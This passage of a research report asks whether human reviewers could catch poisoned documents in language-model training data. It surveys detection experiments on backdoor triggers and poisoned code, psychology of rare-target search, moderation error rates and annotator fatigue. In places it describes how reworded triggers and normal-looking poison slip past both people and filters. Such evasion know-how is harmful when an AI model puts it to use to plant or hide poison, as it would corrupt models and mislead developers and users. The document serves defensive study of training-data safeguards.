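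In *SABER*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the method of Yang and colleagues with three graduate students and short programming tasks. The students knew about poisoning in general but not about the particular attacks. They caught 100% of one conspicuous kind of poison, 85.7% of another, and 3.2% of the kind designed to blend in. The paper describes no clean samples in the test and gives no false positive rate, so a student who flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The 3.2% figure is still informative because the students did not flag everything. However, they saw all three kinds of poison applied to the same task, which may have made the subtle kind look clean by contrast.

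### One odd text among five

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) reports a test with more readers and a simpler question. For each of four backdoors, 34 students saw five inputs to a language model, four clean and one containing a trigger, and picked the one that seemed least natural. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

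Two of the triggers were whole sentences. One was so out of place that 33 of the 34 students (97.1%) picked it out. After the researchers reworded it to suit the surrounding text, the share fell to 44.1%. Eight students (23.5%) picked out the other trigger after it was reworded, compared with about seven expected from guessing. Neither rewording made the attack much more or less effective.

The remaining two backdoors responded to an ordinary topic. The students did worse than chance on these, which is not surprising, since a question on an ordinary topic looks natural.

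Chen and colleagues showed these students only the text that would set off a backdoor. A poisoned training document also contains the behaviour that the attacker wants the model to learn, such as a hostile description of a politician. Someone reading the training data would therefore have more clues than the students did.

### Developers who received insecure code

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying how people respond to the harmful behaviour itself in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. They wanted to know whether software developers could act as the "final line of defense" once a poisoned model is in use. They recruited 30 professionals, 12 of them security experts, and gave each three programming tasks involving encryption, a database and internet addresses. One group had a poisoned assistant that wrote code on request, a second had a poisoned tool that completed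 code as they typed, and a third had no tool.

Developers with the assistant accepted its poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the task, and 70% to 100% of their finished programs were vulnerable. With the completion tool, 30% to 80% were vulnerable. If the three groups were equal in size, each person accounts for ten percentage points, so the exact figures matter less than the general level. The developers may also have written some of the vulnerable code themselves, so the acceptance rate is the better measure of whether they recognised poison.

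Oh and colleagues found that professional developers, many of them trained in security, usually accepted harmful code that was right in front of them. The developers had programs to write, and checking for poison was at most part of the job. The study is therefore a poor test of what a dedicated inspector could do, but a better guide to what people who already look at pretraining data for other reasons would notice.

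### How the tests' designs affect the results

The table compares the tests in which people were looking for poison. For the film reviews, the column for the least visible poison leaves out the kind that hardly worked as an attack.

| Test | Readers | Share poisoned | Most visible poison caught | Least visible poison caught | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, Zeng and colleagues | 48 | 10% | 92% | under 14% | 9% |
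| Film reviews, You and Lowd | 7 | 50% | 78% | 24% | shown on a chart |
| Code, Yang and colleagues | 3 | about 4% | 100% | 4% | 5% to 6% |
| Code, six undergraduates | 6 | 25% | 92% to 100% | 32% to 40% | 11% to 17% |
| Programming tasks, Jin and colleagues | 3 | no clean samples described | 100% | 3% | not reported |
| Model inputs, Chen and colleagues | 34 | 20% | 97% | under 20% | does not apply |

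Having so few readers makes the results imprecise, though it doesn't bias them in either direction. The three engineers in the first code test made 45 judgements about the subtle poison and got two right. Even if those judgements were independent, the true detection rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 15%. Three other engineers might have done several times better and still missed most of the poison.

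Most of the other design choices make people look better than they would in practice:

- **High prevalence.** Readers who meet poison every few samples can learn what it looks like and notice repetition. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Even if recall held up, precision would fall.
- **Warned readers.** Everyone in the table knew that they were looking for something wrong, and the film-review readers had rehearsed with examples. Annotators who check web pages for clutter have no such warning.
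- **Plenty of time.** The engineers stopped when they thought they had found everything. On the subtle set they spent about 20 seconds per sample, which is far more than anyone could give to billions of pages.
- **Short samples.** A reader can take in a sentence or a short function at once. Web pages are usually longer, and a planted passage may be a small part of one. This probably flatters the readers too, although a longer page can also give a passage away by making it look out of place.

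These tests may understate how well human reviewers can detect poison, for two reasons. First, in every test except the one with pictures, the researchers were presenting a new attack whose samples they had designed to be hard to notice. Their results show how people do against a skilled attacker who tries to get past human readers, which many attackers may not do. Second, the readers were beginners at finding poison and had at most a short briefing. A permanent team that had studied confirmed cases might do better, but none of these experiments tested one.

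The recall figures for conspicuous poison are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in real use, while those for subtle poison could be too high or too low.

### Whether people are the final safeguard

The case for human supervision as the last line of defence is that a person may spot an irregularity that an algorithm has no rule for, which is the reason Yang and colleagues give for testing human readers. To be useful in this role, people need to catch poison that software has missed, because high recall on poison that a filter would have removed anyway adds little.

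Some of the evidence suggests that human readers can be a safeguard against poisoned samples that an automated filter misses. Chen and colleagues ran a filter that looks for words that make a text less fluent. It caught only 3.39% of the inputs containing the sentence that 33 of 34 students had found. Jin and colleagues used the same type of filter on the conspicuous poison that their students caught every time, and the attack's success rate fell only from 76.2% to 57.1%.

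Yang and colleagues also tried a statistical detector, which missed most of the subtle poisoned code, as the engineers did. The detector found between 75% and 95% of the two conspicuous kinds, depending on the task, and the engineers found nearly all of them. It found 1.4% of the subtle kind on one task and 29.8% on the other, while the engineers found 4.4%. Adding human readers after the software would have removed very little extra poison.

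Human reviewers can therefore be a final safeguard against text that passes a filter but looks wrong to a person. They are a weak safeguard against poison written to look normal. Having more people read each document would help catch text that looks wrong, since misses there are partly due to inattention. It would help much less with normal-looking poison, which may contain nothing for reviewers to notice.

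Reviewers have to catch at least 60% of a batch of 250 poisoned documents, according to the thresholds from the training experiments. In all six tests, readers beat that rate on the most visible poison and fell short of it on the least visible. But those thresholds come from the gibberish attack, whose random characters are among the most visible kinds of poison. If reviewers read all 250 gibberish documents and caught 78%, the lowest rate for conspicuous poison in the table, they would leave 55 in the corpus.

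## Studies of people searching for rare targets

Poisoned documents would be far rarer in a real corpus than in the tests described so far. If an attacker got 250 documents into a corpus of 250 million, one document in a million would be poisoned. That is far below any rate psychologists have tested, but they have spent decades studying how people search for rare targets, largely because airport screeners and radiologists do this as part of their jobs.

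### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the best-known study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in 100 did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

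Wolfe and a colleague later proposed two causes: when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they say one is present, and they give up looking sooner. A document reviewer might likewise dismiss an odd sentence as bad writing, or skim the second half of a page.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, separates the ability to tell targets from everything else (sensitivity, written *d′*) from the willingness to report one:

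*d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false positive rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a *d′* of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. If this reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag pages but can still tell poisoned pages from clean ones equally well, *d′* stays at 2.56. If recall then falls to 70%, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 2%. With 1% of pages poisoned, the reviewer would make about three wrong flags for every correct one, instead of eleven.

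This reluctance to flag makes sense for a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Such a reviewer would flag fewer pages as poison became rarer, and almost none if one page in a million were poisoned. But a missed poisoned page may matter much more than a false alarm.

The experiments fit this account. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches where targets were rare and searches where they appeared about half the time. Rarity raised the threshold for saying "present" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while any change in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from zero. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because less precise studies tended to report larger shifts. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying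 comparisons.

The film-review readers caught 78% of the most conspicuous poison when half the texts were poisoned. If poison were rare and their threshold for flagging a text shifted as much as in the baggage task, where misses rose from 7% to 30%, they would catch about 43%, assuming nothing else changed. Reviewers with that recall who read all 250 documents of the gibberish attack would leave about 143 in the corpus, more than the 100 that were too few for the attack to work.

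This estimate could be too pessimistic, because document reviewers would rarely learn whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every answer. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn to expect no target. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the shift largely disappeared without feedback.

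People can instead start to count borderline cases as members of a category as clear members become rarer. This happens when they sort items one at a time along a continuous scale and get no feedback. Judging whether a page is manipulative is more like this task than like looking for a gun, because slant is a matter of degree and nobody can tell the reviewer the answer. As real manipulation became rarer, a reviewer might therefore flag honest opinion more often.

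### Professionals and very rare targets

Training doesn't remove the prevalence effect. Controlled studies have found it in both radiologists and baggage screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity alone doesn't explain the screeners' rate, because bags are also cluttered and screeners often spend only about six seconds on each, according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

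Most laboratory studies include targets in 2% to 5% of trials, because rarer targets take too long to test. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science (APS) reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

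The players had less at stake than a screener does. The low rates applied to particular items, not to contraband as a whole, so players found something illegal much more often than they found any one rare item. A data reviewer would likewise see plenty of spam and clutter but hardly ever any sabotage.

Detection in the game fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. At that rate it would reach zero well before one in a million, so the trend can't be extrapolated that far. Detection at that frequency would also be hard to test by experiment, because a person who read 500 pages every working day would meet a one-in-a-million document about once in eight years.

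### Attention over a long watch

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep attention on a task for a long time, has also found that people tend to detect fewer signals as a monotonous task goes on. Possible explanations are that their attention tires or that boredom lets their minds wander. They may also require more evidence before reporting a signal as they gradually learn that signals are rare.

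People also miss a larger share of targets during long monitoring tasks when the targets are rarer. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes experiments in which people monitored simulated security cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when there were two, and 25% when there were 25. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

Attention may not decline in the same way during document review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A web page also stays in view, so a reviewer who notices their mind wandering can reread it. Kunar and colleagues cite recent evidence that the decline may not occur when professionals read mammograms in a clinic, and suggest that finding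 disease is motivating in itself. Reading crawled web pages is unlikely to be as motivating, so records of paid annotators are a better guide to fatigue in that work.

### Tests with emails

Nearly all of this evidence comes from searches of pictures. The closest tests with text involve phishing and other malicious emails. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy again followed a logarithmic curve.

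This evidence is weak. The security company Kaspersky notes that only 33 people took part, all of them students. If the three groups were equal in size, eleven people in the group with the lowest attack rate received three attack emails each, so the main finding depends on about 33 attack emails.

Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, failed to replicate the effect using real emails and a larger set of them, with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Misses, thresholds and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. An effect may still exist, because a 1% condition contains so few attacks that even a fairly large difference could go undetected.

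Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, ran three email experiments and concluded that low prevalence can influence how people classify emails. However, their participants detected phishing at close to chance level in all three experiments. Reviewers may also be barely able to tell subtle poison from clean text, and if so, its rarity can't make detection much worse.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cites a finding that social media users were 59% less likely to click on spam in countries where spam was more common. The prevalence effect would predict this, but such countries differ in many other ways.

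I expect the threshold shift to carry over to reading, at least where reviewers know how rare poison is, because it affects how people decide rather than how well they see. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between medical images, baggage, everyday objects and letters. Reviewers should be at least as tempted to quit early, since a web page of average length takes a couple of minutes to read properly. I don't expect the same of visual guidance, because someone looking for a gun knows roughly what shape to look for and can look straight at it, while a reader has to understand a sentence before noticing that it is false.

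### Attempts to reduce the misses

Researchers have struggled to make people miss fewer rare targets without also raising more false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, according to a summary by Peltier and Becker. These changes included forcing people to answer more slowly, having two people search together and mixing in common targets. The only change that helped was inserting bursts of common targets with feedback.

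*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes that experiment in more detail. People searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 bags were interspersed among these, and in the bursts half the bags contained a target and people got feedback. People then missed no more targets in the ordinary bags than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms. The bursts had lowered their threshold for reporting a target without improving their sensitivity, and such effects wear off within a few dozen trials. Two later studies, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists who check cervical cells for cancer, found that bursts improved sensitivity as well.

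Feedback makes the prevalence effect worse in ordinary searches for rare targets, but it helped here. This is probably because people use feedback to judge how common targets are, and the bursts made targets seem more common than they were. Kunar and colleagues got a similar result by falsely telling volunteers searching mammograms that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the usual rate. The volunteers then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, again with no gain in sensitivity.

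Just telling reviewers to expect poisoned documents may help less. In an experiment in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, people's errors varied with the true rate of targets, not the rate they were told to expect, although they may not have believed what they were told.

Another approach is to ask people which item most resembles the target, instead of whether a target is present. The prevalence effect disappeared when researchers did this. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that this method produces a suspect in every display, and that the effect returned once people had to decide whether the suspect was a real target. A reviewer who picked the oddest page from each batch would likewise have to decide whether it was really poisoned or manipulative.

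Chen and Howe compared two remedies for missed targets that a data team might consider, double reading and catch trials. They based their laboratory task on breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative they tested, a single person read each image and spent the time saved on catch trials, extra images that always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people given catch trials found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

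Double reading helps less when both readers miss the same targets. If each reader misses 30% of targets, both will miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but the second reader adds nothing if they miss the same ones. Wolfe's team found that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. But *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes misses of clearly visible letters as largely random, which would make a second look worthwhile.

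Airports use a form of catch trial called Threat Image Projection, in which software adds a fictitious weapon to an X-ray image and tells the screener when they have spotted it. Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students looking for a letter T among similar shapes. Scattering 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary trials helped the students find more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms did not rise. In a later experiment with eye tracking, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at items resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, but they did not inspect more items.

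That also explains the method's main weakness. When students searched for two letters but every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other letter. Planted documents modelled on known attacks might therefore help reviewers catch similar attacks but not new kinds. They would still let a developer estimate the reviewers' recall for attacks like the planted ones.

Developers could also select reviewers who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that their accuracy when half the displays contained a target correlated at 0.67 with their accuracy when only 10% did. Accuracy on the frequent targets, together with measures of memory, attention, vigilance and introversion, explained more than half of the variation between students in accuracy on the rare ones. A short test with many targets could therefore identify good searchers,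 though the students were looking for letters and the result may not hold for reading.

### Help from software

Breast screening also provides the best evidence that machine support can help people find rare targets. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but this difference could be due to chance. In the interim results, AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

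Lowering people's thresholds could not have produced that result, because false alarms would have risen too, so the software must have added information. A data team would find this hard to copy, since developers of mammography software can learn from many confirmed cancers and nobody has a comparable collection of poisoned web pages. Screening also finds cancer in three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, which is thousands of times the rate of one poisoned page in a million.

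Software can also make the human task harder if it deletes most of the poison before anyone reads the data, because the remainder is then rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox": as automation improves, people become more likely to miss whatever gets past it. Triage has the opposite effect, because it concentrates poison in the part that people read. If software could rank all 250 poisoned documents among the 25,000 most suspicious in a corpus, one in every 100 documents that reviewers read would be poisoned. At that rate, Wolfe's baggage searchers still found 70% of their targets.

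## Moderators and annotators at work: speed, errors and fatigue

Most of these experiments used volunteers who searched for a short time. Social media companies employ thousands of moderators to decide whether posts break their rules, so these companies' figures give a better idea of what a large permanent team could manage. Annotators, who label text or pictures for researchers and AI developers, do similar work, usually in smaller teams.

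### How much one person reviews

The best figures on speed are out of date. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, counted 15,000 people reviewing content for Facebook and Instagram, about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products, and about 1,500 for Twitter. Users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook alone. Split equally among the 15,000 reviewers, that is about 200 items each per day, or one every 2.4 minutes over an eight-hour shift. If reviewers worked five days a week, each had about 280 items per shift, or one every 1.7 minutes. These estimates exclude items from Instagram, which the same group also reviewed.

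This calculation assumes that people looked at every flagged item, but other accounts from the time describe similar speeds. Former YouTube moderators described reviewing 100 to 300 items a day. According to Digital Trends, YouTube said in 2020 that its moderators could not review content for more than five hours a day. At that limit, they would have one to three minutes per item.

Reading a web page takes about as long as a moderator spends on one item. Pages in the K2-V2 web collection average 544 words, so 200 of them come to about 109,000 words, or seven and a half hours of reading at 240 words a minute. A moderator can often judge a picture at a glance, but someone looking for false claims has to read the whole page, since one may be in the last paragraph. Someone checking documents for poison at a moderator's pace would have no time left to look anything up.

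Platforms now rely heavily on software for moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year. TikTok reported 6,287 moderators for the EU in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024, according to Euronews (2024). For the first half of 2026 it reported 3,738, according to Social Media Today, 41% fewer than two years earlier. Some of the fall could come from changes in how TikTok counts. The European Commission points out that the reports varied widely in format until platforms adopted a common template, first used in reports published in February 2026.

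In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. The remaining 6.1 million or so removals involved a person, which is roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators must have reviewed more items than that, because they also review items that they leave up.

A platform with many moderators can also lack coverage in some languages. Euronews found that in 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. A team reviewing a multilingual corpus would likewise have recall close to zero in any language that none of its members could read.

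### How often reviewers are wrong

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded that moderators got more than 10% of their decisions wrong. Barrett calculates that a 10% error rate on three million daily reviews means 300,000 mistakes a day.

Nobody can calculate recall from that admission, because a wrong call can mean either removing a harmless post or leaving a harmful one up. If one flagged item in ten broke the rules, a moderator who approved everything would be wrong 10% of the time and catch no violations. An overall error rate would be even less informative in a search for poisoned documents, because nearly every document is clean.

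The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes a report from late 2025 in which Meta said that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. These figures are compatible because Meta removes only a small fraction of posts. None of them covers the rule-breaking posts that Meta missed.

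The same report does contain a clue about how much reviewers miss. Meta has reviewers label samples of content to estimate how much harmful material users still see. Its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. If the true amount stayed the same and the new labels are right, reviewers had previously been missing about a third of this material.

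That would be a high miss rate for something as easy to see as nudity. It also matters for estimating how much of a corpus is manipulative by having people read a random sample, because training the readers better could raise the estimate by half even if the corpus had not changed. Meta is starting to use AI for these measurements, so its later figures will be less useful as evidence about human reviewers.

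### Why appeals overstate the error rate

Platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of all decisions wrong, since people are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case.

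Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them by mistake. All 24 authors appeal, and so do 56 people whose posts did break the rules. The platform reverses 24 of the 80 appealed decisions, or 30%, although only 2.4% of its removals were wrong.

TikTok's own checks also imply an error rate of 2.4%. The company confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct in the second half of 2025, according to the trade site Global Dating Insights. Earlier figures suggest a somewhat higher rate. Between July and December 2024, TikTok removed nearly 21.2 million items, according to TechCentral.ie's *TikTok struggles for balance between growth and protecting users* (2025), and reinstated almost 1.5 million items after appeals, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). If both counts cover the same kinds of content, TikTok reversed about 7% of its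 removals. The share of wrongful removals could be higher, because some people never appeal.

Software makes many of the decisions that users appeal, so the 30% figure is not a measure of human reviewers either. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review. Meta told the Oversight Board, the independent panel that examines its moderation, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day around the end of 2021. Fifteen thousand reviewers would have had to make more than 6,600 each per day, so software must have made nearly all of them.

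Appeals against removals also leave out the mistake that matters most in a search for poison, which is letting something through. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the Digital Services Act, accepts complaints about posts that a platform left up as well as posts it removed. Its staff check whether the platform followed its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026, counting only the cases in which staff could see the content:

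| Dispute about | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | nearly 3,000 | 59% |

In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Including these cases would raise the overturned share to 88%, but they provide no evidence about accuracy.

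These disputes are an even more selective group than ordinary appeals, so the 63% can't be used as a miss rate. They do show how much people can disagree when applying the same written rules to the same post. Platforms had left up 1,433 posts that users had reported as hate speech, and the centre's staff disagreed with 70% of those decisions.

### Professional reviewers compared with models

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested people and AI models on the same videos for brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers want to avoid. The 1,500 videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 for each of three topics: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Professional reviewers watched up to a minute of each video and decided whether it belonged to its topic,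 and about 55% did.

The researchers then gave the videos to six models with instructions but no extra training. The table shows results for the reviewers and three of the models. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |
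| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | $56 | 4 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | $28 | 2 cents |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed no more of the videos than people did, at about a seventeenth of the cost. But its precision implies that it flagged about 23% of the videos that did not belong to the topic, compared with about 2% for people. Some of the models' mistakes came from taking words out of context. For example, two models classified a video called "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, as drug content.

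If only one in 100 videos had been on the topic and the error rates had stayed the same, about 29% of the reviewers' flags would have been correct, compared with about 4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

The human score is probably too high. The reviewers' own labels served as the correct answers, and a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample. Any mistake the colleague missed counted in the reviewers' favour and against every model that got the video right. The researchers all work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones have probably closed some of the gap.

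Levi and colleagues suggest having a model sort first and people check what it flags. On these videos, that would have removed most of the false alarms. Recall would have been about 95% if people missed the same share of the flagged videos as they did overall, since 0.98 × 0.97 is about 0.95. But this works because the model can recognise alcohol or a battlefield, and people checking its flags would never see the videos it missed.

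### Whether reviewers get worse over time

Laboratory studies of vigilance suggest that people miss more as a monotonous task goes on. Two studies of annotators who worked for weeks or months reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether this also happens on the job.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language they all spoke natively. They mostly had to decide whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. After a practice round, kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Any two of the students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at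 first and roughly 70% of the time at the end.

Two of the three students also began to give the same label several times in a row more often, which the researchers interpret as working on "autopilot". The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. The later runs were only slightly longer than chance would produce, which weakens the evidence for autopilot. In the finished dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and a random sequence with that mix would have runs averaging about 1.6. A change in the mix of tweets might explain part of the increase.

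The best predictor of disagreement was how far apart in time the three students had labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework and exams led the students to spread the later batches over more days. Working faster did not seem to cause the disagreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the practice round to under nine seconds, but the students were no more likely to disagree on tweets they had labelled quickly.

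It is hard to tell whether the gap itself caused harm. The later batches had the longest gaps, so anything else that changed over the two months would produce the same pattern. The students could not see one another's labels in the software, but near-perfect agreement within the same minute might also mean they sometimes worked side by side and discussed the tweets.

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found almost no decline in a much larger group. They analysed about nine million pieces of work from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Over periods of three to nine months, thousands of workers described pictures, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5% between the start and end of their time on a task,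 which was not statistically significant. Workers who checked answers became about 25% faster, and their agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0%.

About 7% of the workers describing pictures and 2% of those writing questions used phrases general enough to fit almost any picture. Their descriptions were still correct, so the accuracy score did not show the loss of effort.

### What could explain the difference

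Part of the answer may be that the crowd workers could leave, take a break or switch to another task whenever they were tired or bored, while the students had batches to finish during exam season. Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,134 workers, 267 of whom could see their score on test questions and had to keep it above 96%. Of those 267, 200 stopped working once they fell below the limit. Workers who were doing badly tended to quit rather than improve, so those who stayed for a long time were mostly good at the task.

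The tasks also required different amounts of judgement. Workers in the crowd experiment had to say whether descriptions such as "the zebras have stripes" matched a picture, which someone can do correctly for months without much thought. The students had to distinguish neutral statements from negative ones, and most of their disagreements were about that distinction. A person's idea of where the line falls can shift from week to week even if they are paying full attention.

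The two teams also measured different things. Hata and colleagues compared each worker's decisions with those of a majority of other workers, so the scores would have stayed level if everyone had become careless in the same way. This probably did not happen on a large scale, because new workers who checked 15,000 of the items six months later reached the same decision 99.3% of the time. The other team measured agreement among three students, which can fall when only one of them changes and doesn't show who was right.

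The crowd study is stronger evidence on fatigue in general, since three students at one university can't tell us much about annotators elsewhere. But the students' task was closer to judging whether a page is slanted. A team looking for strings of random characters might keep up its standard for months, as the crowd workers did, while a team looking for manipulation might gradually change what it counts as manipulative.

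Fatigue would also be much harder to notice in a search for poison. If one document in a million is poisoned, a reviewer who has stopped reading and marks every document "clean" will be right 99.9999% of the time and will agree with careful colleagues on almost every document. Long runs of the same label would not reveal the fatigue, because a careful reviewer would produce them too. A manager would need to plant known poisoned documents in the queue, as airports do with fictitious weapons.

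Choosing reliable people at the start would also help. Hata and colleagues predicted workers' accuracy at the end of the job from their first five tasks, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. As in the laboratory, a test for data reviewers would need plenty of targets.

### Written rules and flagged items

Moderators mostly review flagged posts. In the process Barrett describes, a user or a program reports a post, and a moderator checks it against the platform's written standards. Rule-breaking posts therefore make up a far larger share of the queue than of the platform as a whole. Someone who finds a strange web page has no comparable way to report it to every company that might train a model on it.

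Facebook handled possible falsehoods separately from rule-breaking. It sent suspect posts to more than 60 outside fact-checking organisations, each of which typically assigned only a handful of reporters. That suggests a few hundred fact-checkers, compared with 15,000 moderators, and Barrett reports that there were far more suspect posts than the fact-checkers could check. Reviewers looking for manipulative documents would often have to check facts too, which is slower than moderation, because they can't judge a false claim about a vaccine or a river by comparing it with a list of banned content.

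Nobody has a written rule for covert poison. A developer could write one for the most visible kinds, such as a normal paragraph that breaks off into random characters. Writing one would be much harder for an unfamiliar product code that happens to be a trigger, or for a favourable opinion of a printer. Any rule broad enough to cover those would also cover a lot of honest writing.

Moderation rules improve partly because people complain about bad decisions. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from an explosion, because its rules banned nudity. After a public outcry, it restored the picture and made an exception for newsworthy content. If a reviewer wrongly deleted a page from a training corpus, the page's author would probably never find out, and if a reviewer wrongly kept an attacker's page, the attacker would have no reason to report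 the error.

The closest thing to covert data poisoning in content moderation is the covert influence campaign. In late 2025 Meta disrupted an Iranian network that had been targeting English-speaking users since the summer. The network used invented people, including fake political scientists, to criticise Israel and US foreign policy, and used other accounts to spread their posts. Real people express the same opinions, so a moderator reading a single post would have had little chance of detecting the deception, which lay in the false identities and the coordination between accounts.

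## How well readers recognise false, manipulative and machine-written text

Some poisoned documents contain no trigger and read like ordinary prose. In these, a reviewer can look for false claims, attempts to manipulate the reader, or signs that a machine wrote the text. Researchers have tested how well people spot each of these, mostly in news, essays and encyclopedia articles and without training data in mind.

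### Spotting false claims

People are bad at detecting lies when they have nothing to check them against. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they tended to judge statements true. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.2, compared with 2.56 for the hypothetical reviewer with 90% recall. Police officers and judges seem to do no better than students.

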